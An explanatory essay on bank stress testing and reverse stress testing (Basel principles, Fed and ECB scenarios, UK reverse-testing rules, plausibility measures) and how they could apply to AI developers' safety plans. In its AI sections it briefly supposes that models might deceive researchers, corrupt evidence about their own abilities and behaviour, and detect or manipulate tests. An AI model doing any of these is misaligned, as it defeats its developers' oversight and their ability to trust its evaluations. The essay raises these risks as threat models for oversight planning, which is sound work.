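# Stress Testing and Reverse Stress Testing as a Model for AI Strategy

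## What stress tests, reverse stress tests and AI safety plans are

A stress test assesses whether an institution or plan would hold up under a specified adverse scenario. People usually plan for the conditions they expect. A bank sets money aside for ordinary loan losses, and an AI developer designs safeguards around the kinds of misuse it can foresee. Such plans can work for years and then fail when conditions turn bad. Nobody can prepare for every bad condition, so someone has to choose which ones to test, and most of the disagreement about stress tests is about that choice.

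Banks have made a routine of this. The Basel Committee, in *Stress testing* (2026), gives two reasons for it: stress tests alert managers and supervisors to bad outcomes they did not expect, and they indicate how much money a bank might need to absorb a large shock. (The Committee writes international standards for bank supervision, and the banking definitions below follow its usage.)

### Three ways to test a bank

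Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, so it takes losses before depositors do. Supervisors express it as a ratio. The most important one here is the Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, added up so that riskier ones count for more. A bank with €14 billion of this capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 14%. Bankers measure changes in the ratio in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the bank loses €3 billion and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, the ratio falls by 300 basis points, to 11%.

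The simplest exercise is a sensitivity test, in which analysts change one variable and hold the others constant. They might find that if interest rates rise by two percentage points, the bank's bonds lose €1 billion in value, lowering the ratio from 14% to 13%. The test is quick and the result is easy to read, but it is a little artificial because interest rates seldom move alone.

A full stress test starts from a scenario in which several things go wrong together, such as a deep recession in which unemployment rises sharply and house prices fall by a quarter. Borrowers default, the houses securing their loans sell for less, and the bank's income falls at the same time. Whether the bank passes depends on the hurdle rate, which is the lowest capital ratio that supervisors or managers will accept at the end of the exercise. If losses of €6 billion leave the bank's ratio at 8%, it passes with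 a hurdle rate of 7% but fails with one of 9%.

In a reverse stress test, analysts first specify a failure and then search for scenarios that could produce it. The European Central Bank did this with 110 banks in its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). It told each bank to imagine that its CET1 ratio had fallen by at least 300 basis points, and asked it to design a geopolitical scenario that would cause that fall. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East. Others wrote about an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown of trade between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait.

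"Failure" is a strong word for that target, since the bank in the example above would still have a ratio of 11%. The ECB chose 300 basis points with past crises in mind, as a loss that was material but not excessive. Under the Basel Committee's definition, the fixed outcome can be much worse, such as a breach of regulatory ratios or insolvency. A reverse stress test therefore tests against catastrophe only if the tester chooses a catastrophic outcome as the end point.

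### Severe, probable, plausible, useful

The Basel Committee wants scenarios that are "severe but plausible", meaning well outside normal experience but credible enough to justify preparing for them. The Committee's guidelines open by defining six key terms, but "severe" and "plausible" are not among them. People use these words in different ways, and when they argue about extreme scenarios they often confuse four properties. The table separates these properties, using the example of a bank that is planning its capital and considering a supereruption of the Yellowstone volcano.

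| Property | The question | The supereruption, for a bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | How large is the shock, or the loss it causes? | Extreme |
| Probability | How likely is it over a given period? | Tiny: the last one was some 640,000 years ago |
| Plausibility | Could it happen by a credible causal path? | Yes: it has happened before, and geologists broadly understand how |
| Decision usefulness | Could studying it change what someone does? | Hardly: no realistic amount of capital would help |

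A government that keeps grain reserves would fill in the last row differently, because it could decide to store more grain. Unlike severity and probability, decision usefulness therefore depends on who is using the scenario. An employee opening a malicious email attachment is the opposite sort of scenario. At a large company, this is close to certain to happen in any year, is usually mild, and is well worth planning for.

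A tail scenario comes from the unlikely and severely harmful end of the range of outcomes. It may or may not be plausible or useful to study, and most of the argument about extreme scenarios is about those two properties.

The ECB distinguished between some of these in its 2026 exercise. It asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to that bank, rather than the most likely one. It measured the severity of each shock, such as a fall in GDP, by where it ranked in the historical record. It also warned that a bank which needed shocks "beyond what is statistically plausible" to lose 300 basis points might be low-risk, or might have models that are not sensitive enough to shocks. "Plausible" here means roughly "within the range of past data", which works for GDP and house prices because they have decades of data. For an event with no record, it can only mean what it does in the table, that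 there is a credible causal path to the event, and people can disagree about a causal path much more easily than about a percentile.

### What an AI safety plan contains

An AI safety plan is a developer's published account of how it will keep its most capable models from causing catastrophe. Companies give these plans different names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve plans that existed in December 2025. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a plan. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must define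 measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Most plans centre on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer must provide stronger protections. METR found them in nine of the twelve plans. Developers derive the thresholds from threat models, which METR describes as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. Bank regulators use the same awkward word, "plausible". In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

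Developers then test their models to see whether they have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then and had paused its largest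 planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

All twelve plans in METR's comparison included safeguards for models in use. Anthropic lists filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Eleven of the twelve also covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges OpenAI's measures by stage. OpenAI contains models in sealed-off computer environments during research, monitors them closely once its own staff use them, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when customers get access.

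Conditions for pausing have changed the most. METR counted nine plans with conditions for halting a deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. One of the eight was Anthropic's, which has since been rewritten. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised to stop if it could not put the required protections in place in time, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. It now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will delay until it does at least as well. Neither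 commitment covers a close race against developers with weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In that case, the company says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. The delay is six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

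The newest part of AI safety plans is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction after finding fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It now recommends that each developer in the industry make a "strong argument" that a given harm will not happen.

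This shift makes stress testing more relevant to AI than it was a few years ago. Unlike a list of controls, an argument has premises, and a tester can look for conditions that would make them false, especially conditions that would undermine several at once. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one condition makes several safeguards fail together. Anthropic itself describes a possible case, in which AI systems might come to do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments while also being good at deception. Such a model could corrupt the evidence about its abilities, the evidence about its behaviour and the analysis of both.

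### Models, plans and institutions

Testing a model means giving it tasks and watching what it does. OpenAI did this when it judged Astra's hacking ability, and nearly everything people in the field call "evaluation" works this way. The nearest equivalent in banking is a credit check on one borrower.

Testing a developer's plan means checking whether the arrangements around the model would still work when something goes wrong. For example, the evaluations might miss a dangerous ability, or a thief might take the weights in the same week that a rival releases a stronger model. A tester would ask whether anyone would notice, who would have the authority to stop the deployment, and whether they would use it. A model can pass every test it faces even if the plan around it would fail in these scenarios. Anthropic will not guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its own models, because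 they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. By its own account, then, its evaluations could plausibly mislead it, though nobody can estimate how often that would happen.

Some outside assessments already cover more than the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other groups would assess its safeguards and monitoring systems, as well as the alignment of its models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Assessing safeguards as they stand today is an audit, which becomes a stress test when the assessors add an adverse scenario and ask what protection would remain.

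Public institutions can fail too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a managed pace for the whole field. Each of these would probably need some public body to receive information, understand it and act on it, perhaps within days. Testing that body means checking whether it could do this. One common method is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through the decisions they would make as a fictional crisis unfolds.

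Tests across many organisations can also reveal problems that can't be seen in any single plan. The ECB found that many of its 110 banks planned to rescue themselves with similar measures, which may work less well if everyone takes them at once. AI developers would have the same problem if they all relied on help from the same small agency.

The case for borrowing from bank supervision applies to plans and institutions, since model testing already has its own methods. Bank regulators argue for scenarios that are severe but plausible. Supporters of reverse stress testing prefer to start with the failure, because people tend to leave out scenarios they find hard to imagine. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued around 1960 that a country that refused to study nuclear war would be worse prepared for one. His opponents replied that studying nuclear war made it easier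 to accept. American defence planners of the 1960s worked with a "higher-than-expected threat", in which Soviet forces exceeded the intelligence forecast but stayed within what the Soviet Union could technically achieve.

Some people want AI developers' plans tested against extreme scenarios, even when nobody can agree how likely they are. Some of their tools come from robust decision making, which means choosing a strategy by how well it does across many possible futures, without first agreeing on their probabilities. Others consider extreme scenarios a poor guide to policy. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can judge how plausible a scenario is without a historical record, whether stress tests have ever found weaknesses before real failures exposed them, what crisis exercises about AI have shown so far, and who could test a developer and act on a failed test.

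## The bank regulators' case for severe but plausible scenarios

Large banks were already running stress tests before the financial crisis of 2007–09, and the results were reassuring. Even the scenarios they called "severe" typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), published during the crisis, found that these projected losses were small compared with both the capital banks had held beforehand and their actual losses in the crisis.

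The modern standard is a response to that failure. Regulators wanted much harsher tests, but they limited how harsh a test could be by requiring scenarios to be plausible. The two requirements have separate justifications.

### Why the earlier tests were too mild

Some of the causes were technical. Most banks' risk models estimated future losses from past data, and the recent past had been calm. The models also assumed that markets would keep moving together as they usually did. In the crisis, mortgage defaults pushed down the prices of securities built from mortgages, and investors stopped buying them, which left banks with loans they had planned to sell. Because nobody knew who was holding the losses, banks became reluctant to lend to one another. Testing each of these shocks separately would have missed most of the damage. Replaying an older crisis would have missed it too, because the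 products at the centre of this one were new.

Other causes had more to do with how banks worked. At some banks, risk staff ran the tests alone and the business units did not believe the results. The Basel Committee described banks that had not brought together their retail lenders, who were cutting their exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and their traders, who remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. Risk managers at many banks also struggled to get senior managers to accept harsher scenarios, and boards often dismissed extreme or unusual ones as implausible.

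That last finding is awkward for the regulators, because boards had used the word "plausible" to reject the scenarios they most needed, and the standard still calls for scenarios that are "severe but plausible."

The Committee responded with 21 principles, 15 for banks and 6 for supervisors. Banks should use a range of scenarios, including forward-looking ones, and account for how one bank's reaction can worsen another's position. They should question whether their hedges would work if many institutions tried the same thing at once. Some scenarios should be bad enough to make the bank insolvent. The results have to reach people who can change the bank's strategy. Supervisors should challenge scenarios that look too mild, order corrections when a bank ignores its test results, and consider giving all banks a common scenario.

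In 2018 the Basel Committee replaced these with nine shorter principles, which it republished in January 2026. The fourth says that scenarios must be severe and varied enough to be a meaningful test of a bank's resilience. The Committee then restates this as "sufficiently severe but plausible". A bank or supervisor that leaves out a material risk must explain why in writing. Scenarios may depart from history when new weaknesses appear or when the historical data contain no severe crisis, so a lack of precedent alone does not make a scenario implausible.

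### The argument for severity

The Committee argued in 2009 that after a long run of good years, memories of bad ones fade, and banks become complacent and charge too little for risk. New products add to the problem because they often grow fastest during a boom, before anyone has seen how they lose money. A bank therefore learns less from its own data when the recent past has been calm, and has a greater need for someone to insist on a bad scenario.

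Managers also have a reason to prefer mild tests. A harsh test may reveal a weakness that is expensive to fix, perhaps in the bank's most profitable business. In a boom, a manager who gives up that business loses income immediately, but the benefit comes only if there is a crisis. This is probably why so many of the 2009 principles concern boards and supervisors rather than modelling, since better models would not have helped a bank whose board refused to run the scenario.

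### The argument for an upper limit

The first reason to limit how severe the scenarios are is that capital is costly. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the central bank, which also supervises large banks) uses its stress test to set part of each bank's capital requirement, so a harsher scenario generally means a higher requirement. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, every extra percentage point of modelled loss adds about $10 billion to the capital it must have. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, and banks argue that this makes them lend less or charge more. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig have argued that banks exaggerate the cost to society, since a safer bank can also borrow more cheaply. Even on their view there has to be a limit, because one can always imagine a worse recession, and a regulator who required enough capital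 for every one of them would end up requiring banks to fund themselves entirely with their owners' money.

The second reason is that a test has to persuade the board, which will not change its strategy because of a scenario it considers fantasy. The Committee valued plausible scenarios partly because directors can understand them more easily than the output of a statistical model, and can discuss how they would respond. This is a good reason to give a scenario a clear story, but not to make it milder, given what boards found implausible in 2006.

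The third reason is that a scenario which every bank fails does not separate strong banks from weak ones. Suppose three banks have capital ratios of 10%, 12% and 15%, and the pass mark is 7%. Only the first bank fails if a shock lowers each ratio by four percentage points, but all three fail if it lowers each ratio by twelve.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who sees the banks' ratios after the twelve-point shock (−2%, 0% and 3%) can still rank them. The pass mark can also fail to separate banks when the shock is milder. *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario* (Wolak, 2026) reports that all 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's 2026 test stayed above the minimum despite $708 billion of modelled losses. Banks differ in how far their capital falls, and a regulator can measure that at almost any level of severity.

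Cost is the main reason of the three, and it applies because the Fed uses the results to set capital requirements. A bank that runs a scenario only to learn from it pays for little more than the analysts' time, so it can afford to use more extreme scenarios.

### How the Federal Reserve sets its scenario

The Fed has a published rule for unemployment, the variable around which it builds the rest of its "severely adverse" scenario. The rate normally rises by between three and five percentage points. If that would leave it below 10%, the Fed generally raises it to 10% anyway, which is about the average peak of the three most recent severe US recessions when it wrote the rule. In symbols, with U for the starting rate:

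peak = the larger of 10% and U + (3 to 5 points)

The floor makes the test harder when unemployment is low. Unemployment has to rise by 6.5 points from a starting rate of 3.5%, but by only four points from 6%. When unemployment is already high, the floor has no effect and the Fed can choose a smaller increase. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) clarified that the increase may be less than four points under certain economic conditions.

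The Fed does this to avoid procyclicality, meaning anything that makes booms bigger and recessions deeper. A test that made today's conditions somewhat worse would be mild in a boom, when banks are lending freely, and harsh in a recession, when the economy most needs them to keep lending.

In 2026 the starting rate was 4.5%, so the floor applied and unemployment rose by 5.5 points, more than the normal range. The scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* begins with a sudden loss of appetite for risk among investors and develops into a severe global recession. These are its main numbers:

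| Measure | What happens in the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Unemployment | Rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | Fall by about 58% in three quarters |
| House prices | Fall by 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall by 39% |
| Expected share-price volatility (the VIX index) | Rises from 26% to a peak of 72% |
| Extra interest on medium-grade corporate bonds, compared with government bonds | Rises from 1 percentage point to 5.7 |

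Banks with large trading operations also have to assume a separate shock to market prices, and those with large trading or custody businesses (custody means holding securities for clients) have to assume that their biggest counterparty defaults.

The rule still lets the Fed choose from a range of values for some of these variables. For market volatility and bond spreads, it chose values in or near the harshest third of the range, partly because share prices had risen by about 41% in two years. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposes similar guides for more variables, which would narrow the Fed's discretion.

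Banks came through the 2026 scenario comfortably. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. The banks may have become stronger, or the scenario may have missed their weaknesses, and the result alone cannot show which.

### The Bank of England tests harder in good times

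The Bank of England has followed the same logic more openly, varying the severity of its main scenario with the financial cycle since 2016. When households have borrowed heavily and asset prices are high, the economy has further to fall, so the Bank uses a more severe scenario. After a crash, when much of the damage has already happened, it can use a milder one.

The results help the Bank of England set a countercyclical buffer, a layer of capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, the Bank cut this buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero so that banks could keep lending. The scenario has to be harsh when a crisis seems least likely, because a regulator that waits until one looks likely before it demands more capital will be asking banks to raise money when investors are least willing to provide it.

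The Bank of England now runs its main capital test every other year. In its 2025 scenario, British unemployment rises to 8.5%, house prices fall by 28%, and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8%. In the American scenario for 2026, short-term interest rates fall. Both could happen, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession but may have to raise them if inflation caused it. A bank could survive one scenario and be badly hurt by the other, and the "severe but plausible" standard is no basis for choosing between them.

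This is an argument for using several scenarios, but many supervisors do not use several. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) drew on a survey of 31 authorities in 23 countries. About four in ten used a single adverse scenario, three in ten used two, and the rest used three or more.

### How the ECB measures severity

Economists at the European Central Bank have gone furthest in trying to quantify the "severe but plausible" standard. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, November 2025) compares the scenarios from several rounds of the EU-wide stress test, using measures based on past recessions and on the range of possible future outcomes.

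The simplest measure is a score based on history. A variable scores 0 if it gets as bad as it did in the average mild recession, and 100 if it matches the worst episode on record. For example, if GDP fell by 1% in mild recessions and by 5% in the worst, a scenario with a 4% fall would score 75. The economists then average the scores across variables. One version gives more weight to the variables that reduce banks' capital the most. On these measures, the 2023 and 2025 scenarios were the most severe so far.

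A more ambitious measure accounts for how variables move together. Unemployment of 10% is more surprising if share prices are booming than if they have collapsed. The economists fitted a statistical model to eight variables for each euro area country, including GDP, unemployment, house prices and interest rates. They then calculated how large the model's random shocks would have to be to turn the official baseline forecast into the adverse scenario.

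They express the answer as the bias of a coin. A value of 0.5 is a fair coin, meaning that the model needs no push at all, and values close to 1 mean that it needs an enormous one. The underlying formula is

q = ½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−2D/N))]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and N is the number of shocks. With eight variables over twelve quarters, N is 96.

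The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario close to 0.90. A single shock of 3.5 standard deviations would score 0.67, and it would take an implausibly large shock of ten standard deviations to score 0.90. But pushing all 96 shocks by about one standard deviation each would also score 0.90, and a shock of that size is unremarkable by itself. The 2025 scenario is extreme because many things go moderately wrong, in the same direction, for three years.

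By this measure, the 2025 scenario was slightly milder than the 2023 one. The ranking reverses once Figueres and colleagues allow for the state of the economy at the start. Financial stress was already high in 2022, just before the 2023 test, so a deep recession was less surprising then. When they compared each scenario's GDP path with the worst 5%, 10% and 20% of outcomes implied by that scenario's financial stress, the 2025 path was further into the tail. A third method, which allows for debt and other slow-building risks, also ranked the 2025 scenario as more severe. Applying the 2025 shocks to the conditions of earlier tests changed three-year GDP growth by 0.9 percentage points in the 2023 test and 3.0 points in the 2021 test.

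The economists also warn against judging a scenario by how much capital the banks lose in it. Higher interest rates may hurt the economy but raise a bank's income, and a severe scenario does little damage to banks that are not exposed to it.

These careful measurements mostly capture severity. The article defines plausibility as the "validity (likelihood)" of an extreme event, which makes it a kind of probability, so a higher score on the coin measure means a scenario is both more severe and less plausible. Anyone who wants a "severe but plausible" scenario therefore has to decide what score is too high to be plausible. The economists suggest 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for such scenarios, partly because earlier researchers had described one scoring 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible, but they do not name an upper bound. The comparison with the worst 5% to 20% of outcomes comes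 closer to providing one, although somebody still has to decide that 5% is acceptable and, say, 0.1% is not.

### The UK's operational resilience rules

British regulators also use the phrase "severe but plausible" for a different exercise. In March 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its services running or restore them after a disruption. Firms had until March 2025 to comply in full.

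A firm first lists its important business services, those whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For a high-street bank, these would include payments and cash withdrawals. It then works out which people, buildings, computer systems and suppliers each service depends on. For each service it sets an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption it could tolerate, which must be expressed at least partly as a length of time. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

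Suppose a bank decides that its customers can manage without payments for 24 hours. The testers assume that an attacker has corrupted the payments database, and ask how long it would take to restore a clean copy. Eighteen hours would be within the bank's tolerance, but if it would take three days, the bank needs better backups or another way to make urgent payments.

Nobody has to estimate how likely the attack is, because the regulators tell firms to assume that the disruption has already happened. Firms can make a test harder by removing more resources or keeping them unavailable for longer. Probability still matters a little when a firm decides which weakness to fix first. But a clean backup is useful after a cyberattack, a fire or a botched software update, so the firm can justify having one without knowing which will happen.

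The word "plausible" matters less here than in a capital test. It is there mainly so that firms don't have to promise the impossible. The regulators accept that a bank may not be able to keep its services within tolerance if, for example, the national electricity or telecommunications network goes down. Even then, it is useful for the bank to know that such an outage would push its services out of tolerance.

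In a capital test, each harsher recession calls for more capital, so the regulator has to stop somewhere on the scale of severity. In a resilience test, the tolerance limits the cost by giving the firm a fixed target, based on how much harm its customers can bear. A firm can aim for that target without decades of data on disasters, which makes resilience tests easier to apply to AI developers than the Fed's capital tests. AI developers have no equivalent of the last three severe recessions, but they could still assume that a safeguard has failed and measure how long it takes to notice and respond.

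### Who decides what is plausible?

Part of "plausible" can be checked and argued about on technical grounds, such as whether a scenario's shocks are consistent with one another. The Federal Reserve applied this test in 2026. It had published draft scenarios in October 2025 and received five comments, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. In the final version, it reduced the shocks to some commodities and to a class of mortgage-backed bonds. Fed staff explained that the changes would improve the shocks' "joint plausibility" without materially changing the overall severity.

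Historical data cannot set the upper limit on severity, because the fact that unemployment has reached 10% before does not establish that 14% is too much to prepare for. In 2009 the Basel Committee concluded that estimating the probability of a stress event in advance is problematic, because statistical relationships tend to break down under stress, and it asked for more expert judgement. Under its current guidelines, banks should design their own scenarios to reflect the board's appetite for risk. That is a reasonable way to run a business, but the severity of an internal test then depends partly on how much the board is willing to lose.

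Before 2007, "plausible" often meant whatever the bank being tested would accept. Common scenarios let the supervisor decide much of what counts as plausible, which is probably the most important change since the crisis. The standard's wording hardly changed, since people already described stress tests as "severe but plausible" in 2009.

Banks have since gained more say. On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banking groups, which had sued the Fed in December 2024 seeking more transparency and a larger role, welcomed the result. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements while leaving their overall level about the same, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*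 (鲍). Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

The 2026 scenarios give Barr's worry limited support, since the Fed took comments and kept the overall severity. But most of the pressure will be toward milder scenarios, because banks have good reason to argue that a shock is implausibly large and almost no reason to argue that one is too small. Banks can now comment every year, and their arguments will become harder to resist during a long boom, as fewer people at the Fed remember the last crisis.

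## The case for starting from failure and working backwards

When banks object to a supervisor's scenario, they usually say it is too severe, arguing for example that house prices won't fall by 30% or that unemployment won't reach 10%. This objection doesn't work against a reverse stress test, because the supervisor has already fixed the loss and is asking the bank how it could happen. The bank has to look for routes to that loss before it can conclude that they are all far-fetched.

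The main argument for starting from failure is that a fixed scenario tests only the risks its author thought of. Suppose a supervisor writes a housing crash scenario for every bank, including one that lends mostly to shipping companies. That bank passes, and the supervisor learns that it would survive a wave of mortgage defaults, which was never likely to ruin it. The bank's shipping lenders know what could ruin it, but the scenario doesn't use their knowledge. If the supervisor instead asks how the bank might lose a third of its capital, the bank has to consult them to answer.

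David Aikman, who directs Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, thinks that ordinary stress tests now reassure more than they inform. In the Bank of England's 2021 test, world GDP growth fell by about seven standard deviations and no major bank fell below its hurdle rate, a result he finds hard to believe, as he explains in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). The test assumed that banks could still borrow, that no large foreign bank would collapse in a disorderly way, and that banks knew in advance when the recession would be at its worst. Supervisors also have little reason to look for trouble, since a bad result would suggest that they had let weaknesses build up. Aikman would rather they used reverse tests to ask what it would take "to break the system".

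### A British rule from 2009

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and insurers until 2013, made reverse stress testing compulsory after the financial crisis. Langton (2009) reported the decision in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* on 11 December 2009 and said firms had 12 months to comply. The rule took effect on 14 December 2010 for banks, building societies and insurers, and in March 2011 for large investment firms.

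The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010) requires a firm to carry out stress tests that "test its business plan to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the firm is willing to accept, it must act to prevent or reduce that risk. The FSA also kept the power to order specific measures if the firm's own were not enough.

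MPA's *FSA strengthens stress testing* quotes the regulator's reasoning that firms had to know what could cause their business to fail before they could manage the risk. Some firms were unhappy that Britain was acting before other countries, and one asked how it could get its board to approve a test that foreign regulators did not require. The requirement has nevertheless outlasted the FSA. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023) keeps the phrase about testing a business plan to failure, and the Basel Committee now recommends that banks use reverse tests to find their core vulnerabilities.

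### How a firm works backwards

A firm begins by defining failure. The FSA defined it as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business, for example because other banks refuse to trade with it or its shareholders refuse to put in more money. That can happen well before the firm runs out of capital, so a test of capital ratios alone would miss it.

The next step is to list the ways the failure could happen. In *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, the Financial Services Authority suggested that firms could start at any point in the chain of events and fill in the rest. They could start with a cause, such as heavy lending to one risky sector, or with a late effect, such as revenue drying up. The regulator required them to look three to five years ahead and include both slow declines and sudden shocks,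 such as the discovery of a large fraud. A firm could even submit a scenario in which it was too cautious and lost its customers to bolder competitors.

A scenario counted only if the firm still failed after using every remedy it already had. This condition is demanding because a plan to cut dividends and sell some loans makes many scenarios look survivable.

The firm then narrows down the list. Plausibility still matters here, because the FSA wanted scenarios that were "adverse but plausible". But the firm has already assumed the failure, so it uses plausibility to compare the routes to it, rather than to decide whether a scenario is worth running at all, as it would in an ordinary test. Suppose a bank finds three routes, with annual probabilities of 1 in 500, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. A board might dismiss each of them as too unlikely to discuss. But if one of the three does ruin the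 bank, there is about a 77% chance it will be the 1-in-500 route, so the bank should work on that one first.

The bank can reach that conclusion just by ranking its scenarios by likelihood, and the FSA told firms that they could do this without assigning a number to any of them. This is probably the method's easiest feature to use outside banking, for instance on an AI developer's safety plan, because people can often agree that one route to failure is more credible than another when they would never agree on how likely either is.

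The last step is to strengthen the business while there is still time. The bank might find that it could have survived by borrowing from the central bank against its mortgages, but that the legal paperwork would have taken three months, so it can do the paperwork now. The FSA wanted firms to improve their existing remedies and put in place the conditions for new ones. It also planned to look across firms for shared weaknesses, such as reliance on one outside supplier whose collapse would bring down several of them.

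The FSA also said that it would not turn the results directly into higher capital requirements. That removed the main reason for keeping scenarios mild and gave firms less reason to hide what they found, but it also meant that a firm could complete the exercise, file it and change very little. Firms also had to document only how they chose their final scenarios, not which ones they had rejected as too unlikely. Boards had made some of their worst mistakes before the crisis when rejecting scenarios, and a supervisor reading the submission might see no sign of such mistakes.

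### Measuring how far away a failure is

Where there are good data, a bank can search for its most plausible failure mathematically. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measured plausibility as distance from normal conditions. With a single variable, that distance is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With several variables it is the Mahalanobis distance:

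D = √(r′ S⁻¹ r)

Here r lists the shocks, meaning how far each variable has moved from its expected value. S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable usually moves and how closely the variables move together. A larger D means a less plausible scenario. Shocks that usually occur together, such as rising unemployment and falling house prices, give a smaller D than shocks of the same size that usually don't.

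A bank can set a limit on D and look for the worst loss within that limit, as Breuer and colleagues did. It can also fix a loss and look for the scenario with the smallest D that causes it, which is a reverse stress test.

In an invented example, a bank's capital ratio depends on unemployment and house prices. Unemployment shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, house-price falls have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The capital ratio falls by 0.5 points for each point that unemployment rises and by 0.05 points for each point that house prices fall. The problem is to find the most plausible combination of shocks that would lower the ratio by 3 points.

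The variances are 1.5² = 2.25 and 8² = 64, and the covariance is 0.5 × 1.5 × 8 = 6. Write the two sensitivities as w = (0.5, 0.05). The standard deviation of the bank's loss is then

√(w′Sw) = √(0.5² × 2.25 + 0.05² × 64 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 6) = √1.0225 ≈ 1.01 points

A 3-point loss is therefore 3 ÷ 1.01 = 2.97 standard deviations away, and no scenario that causes it can have a smaller D. The nearest such scenario is r = 3 × Sw ÷ (w′Sw), which is a 4.2-point rise in unemployment and an 18.2% fall in house prices. The table compares it with other scenarios that cause the same 3-point loss.

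| Scenario | Rise in unemployment (points) | Fall in house prices (%) | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest scenario | 4.2 | 18.2 | 2.97 |
| Unemployment rises, and house prices fall as much as they usually do with it | 4.7 | 12.6 | 3.16 |
| Only unemployment moves | 6.0 | 0 | 4.62 |
| Only house prices move | 0 | 60.0 | 8.66 |

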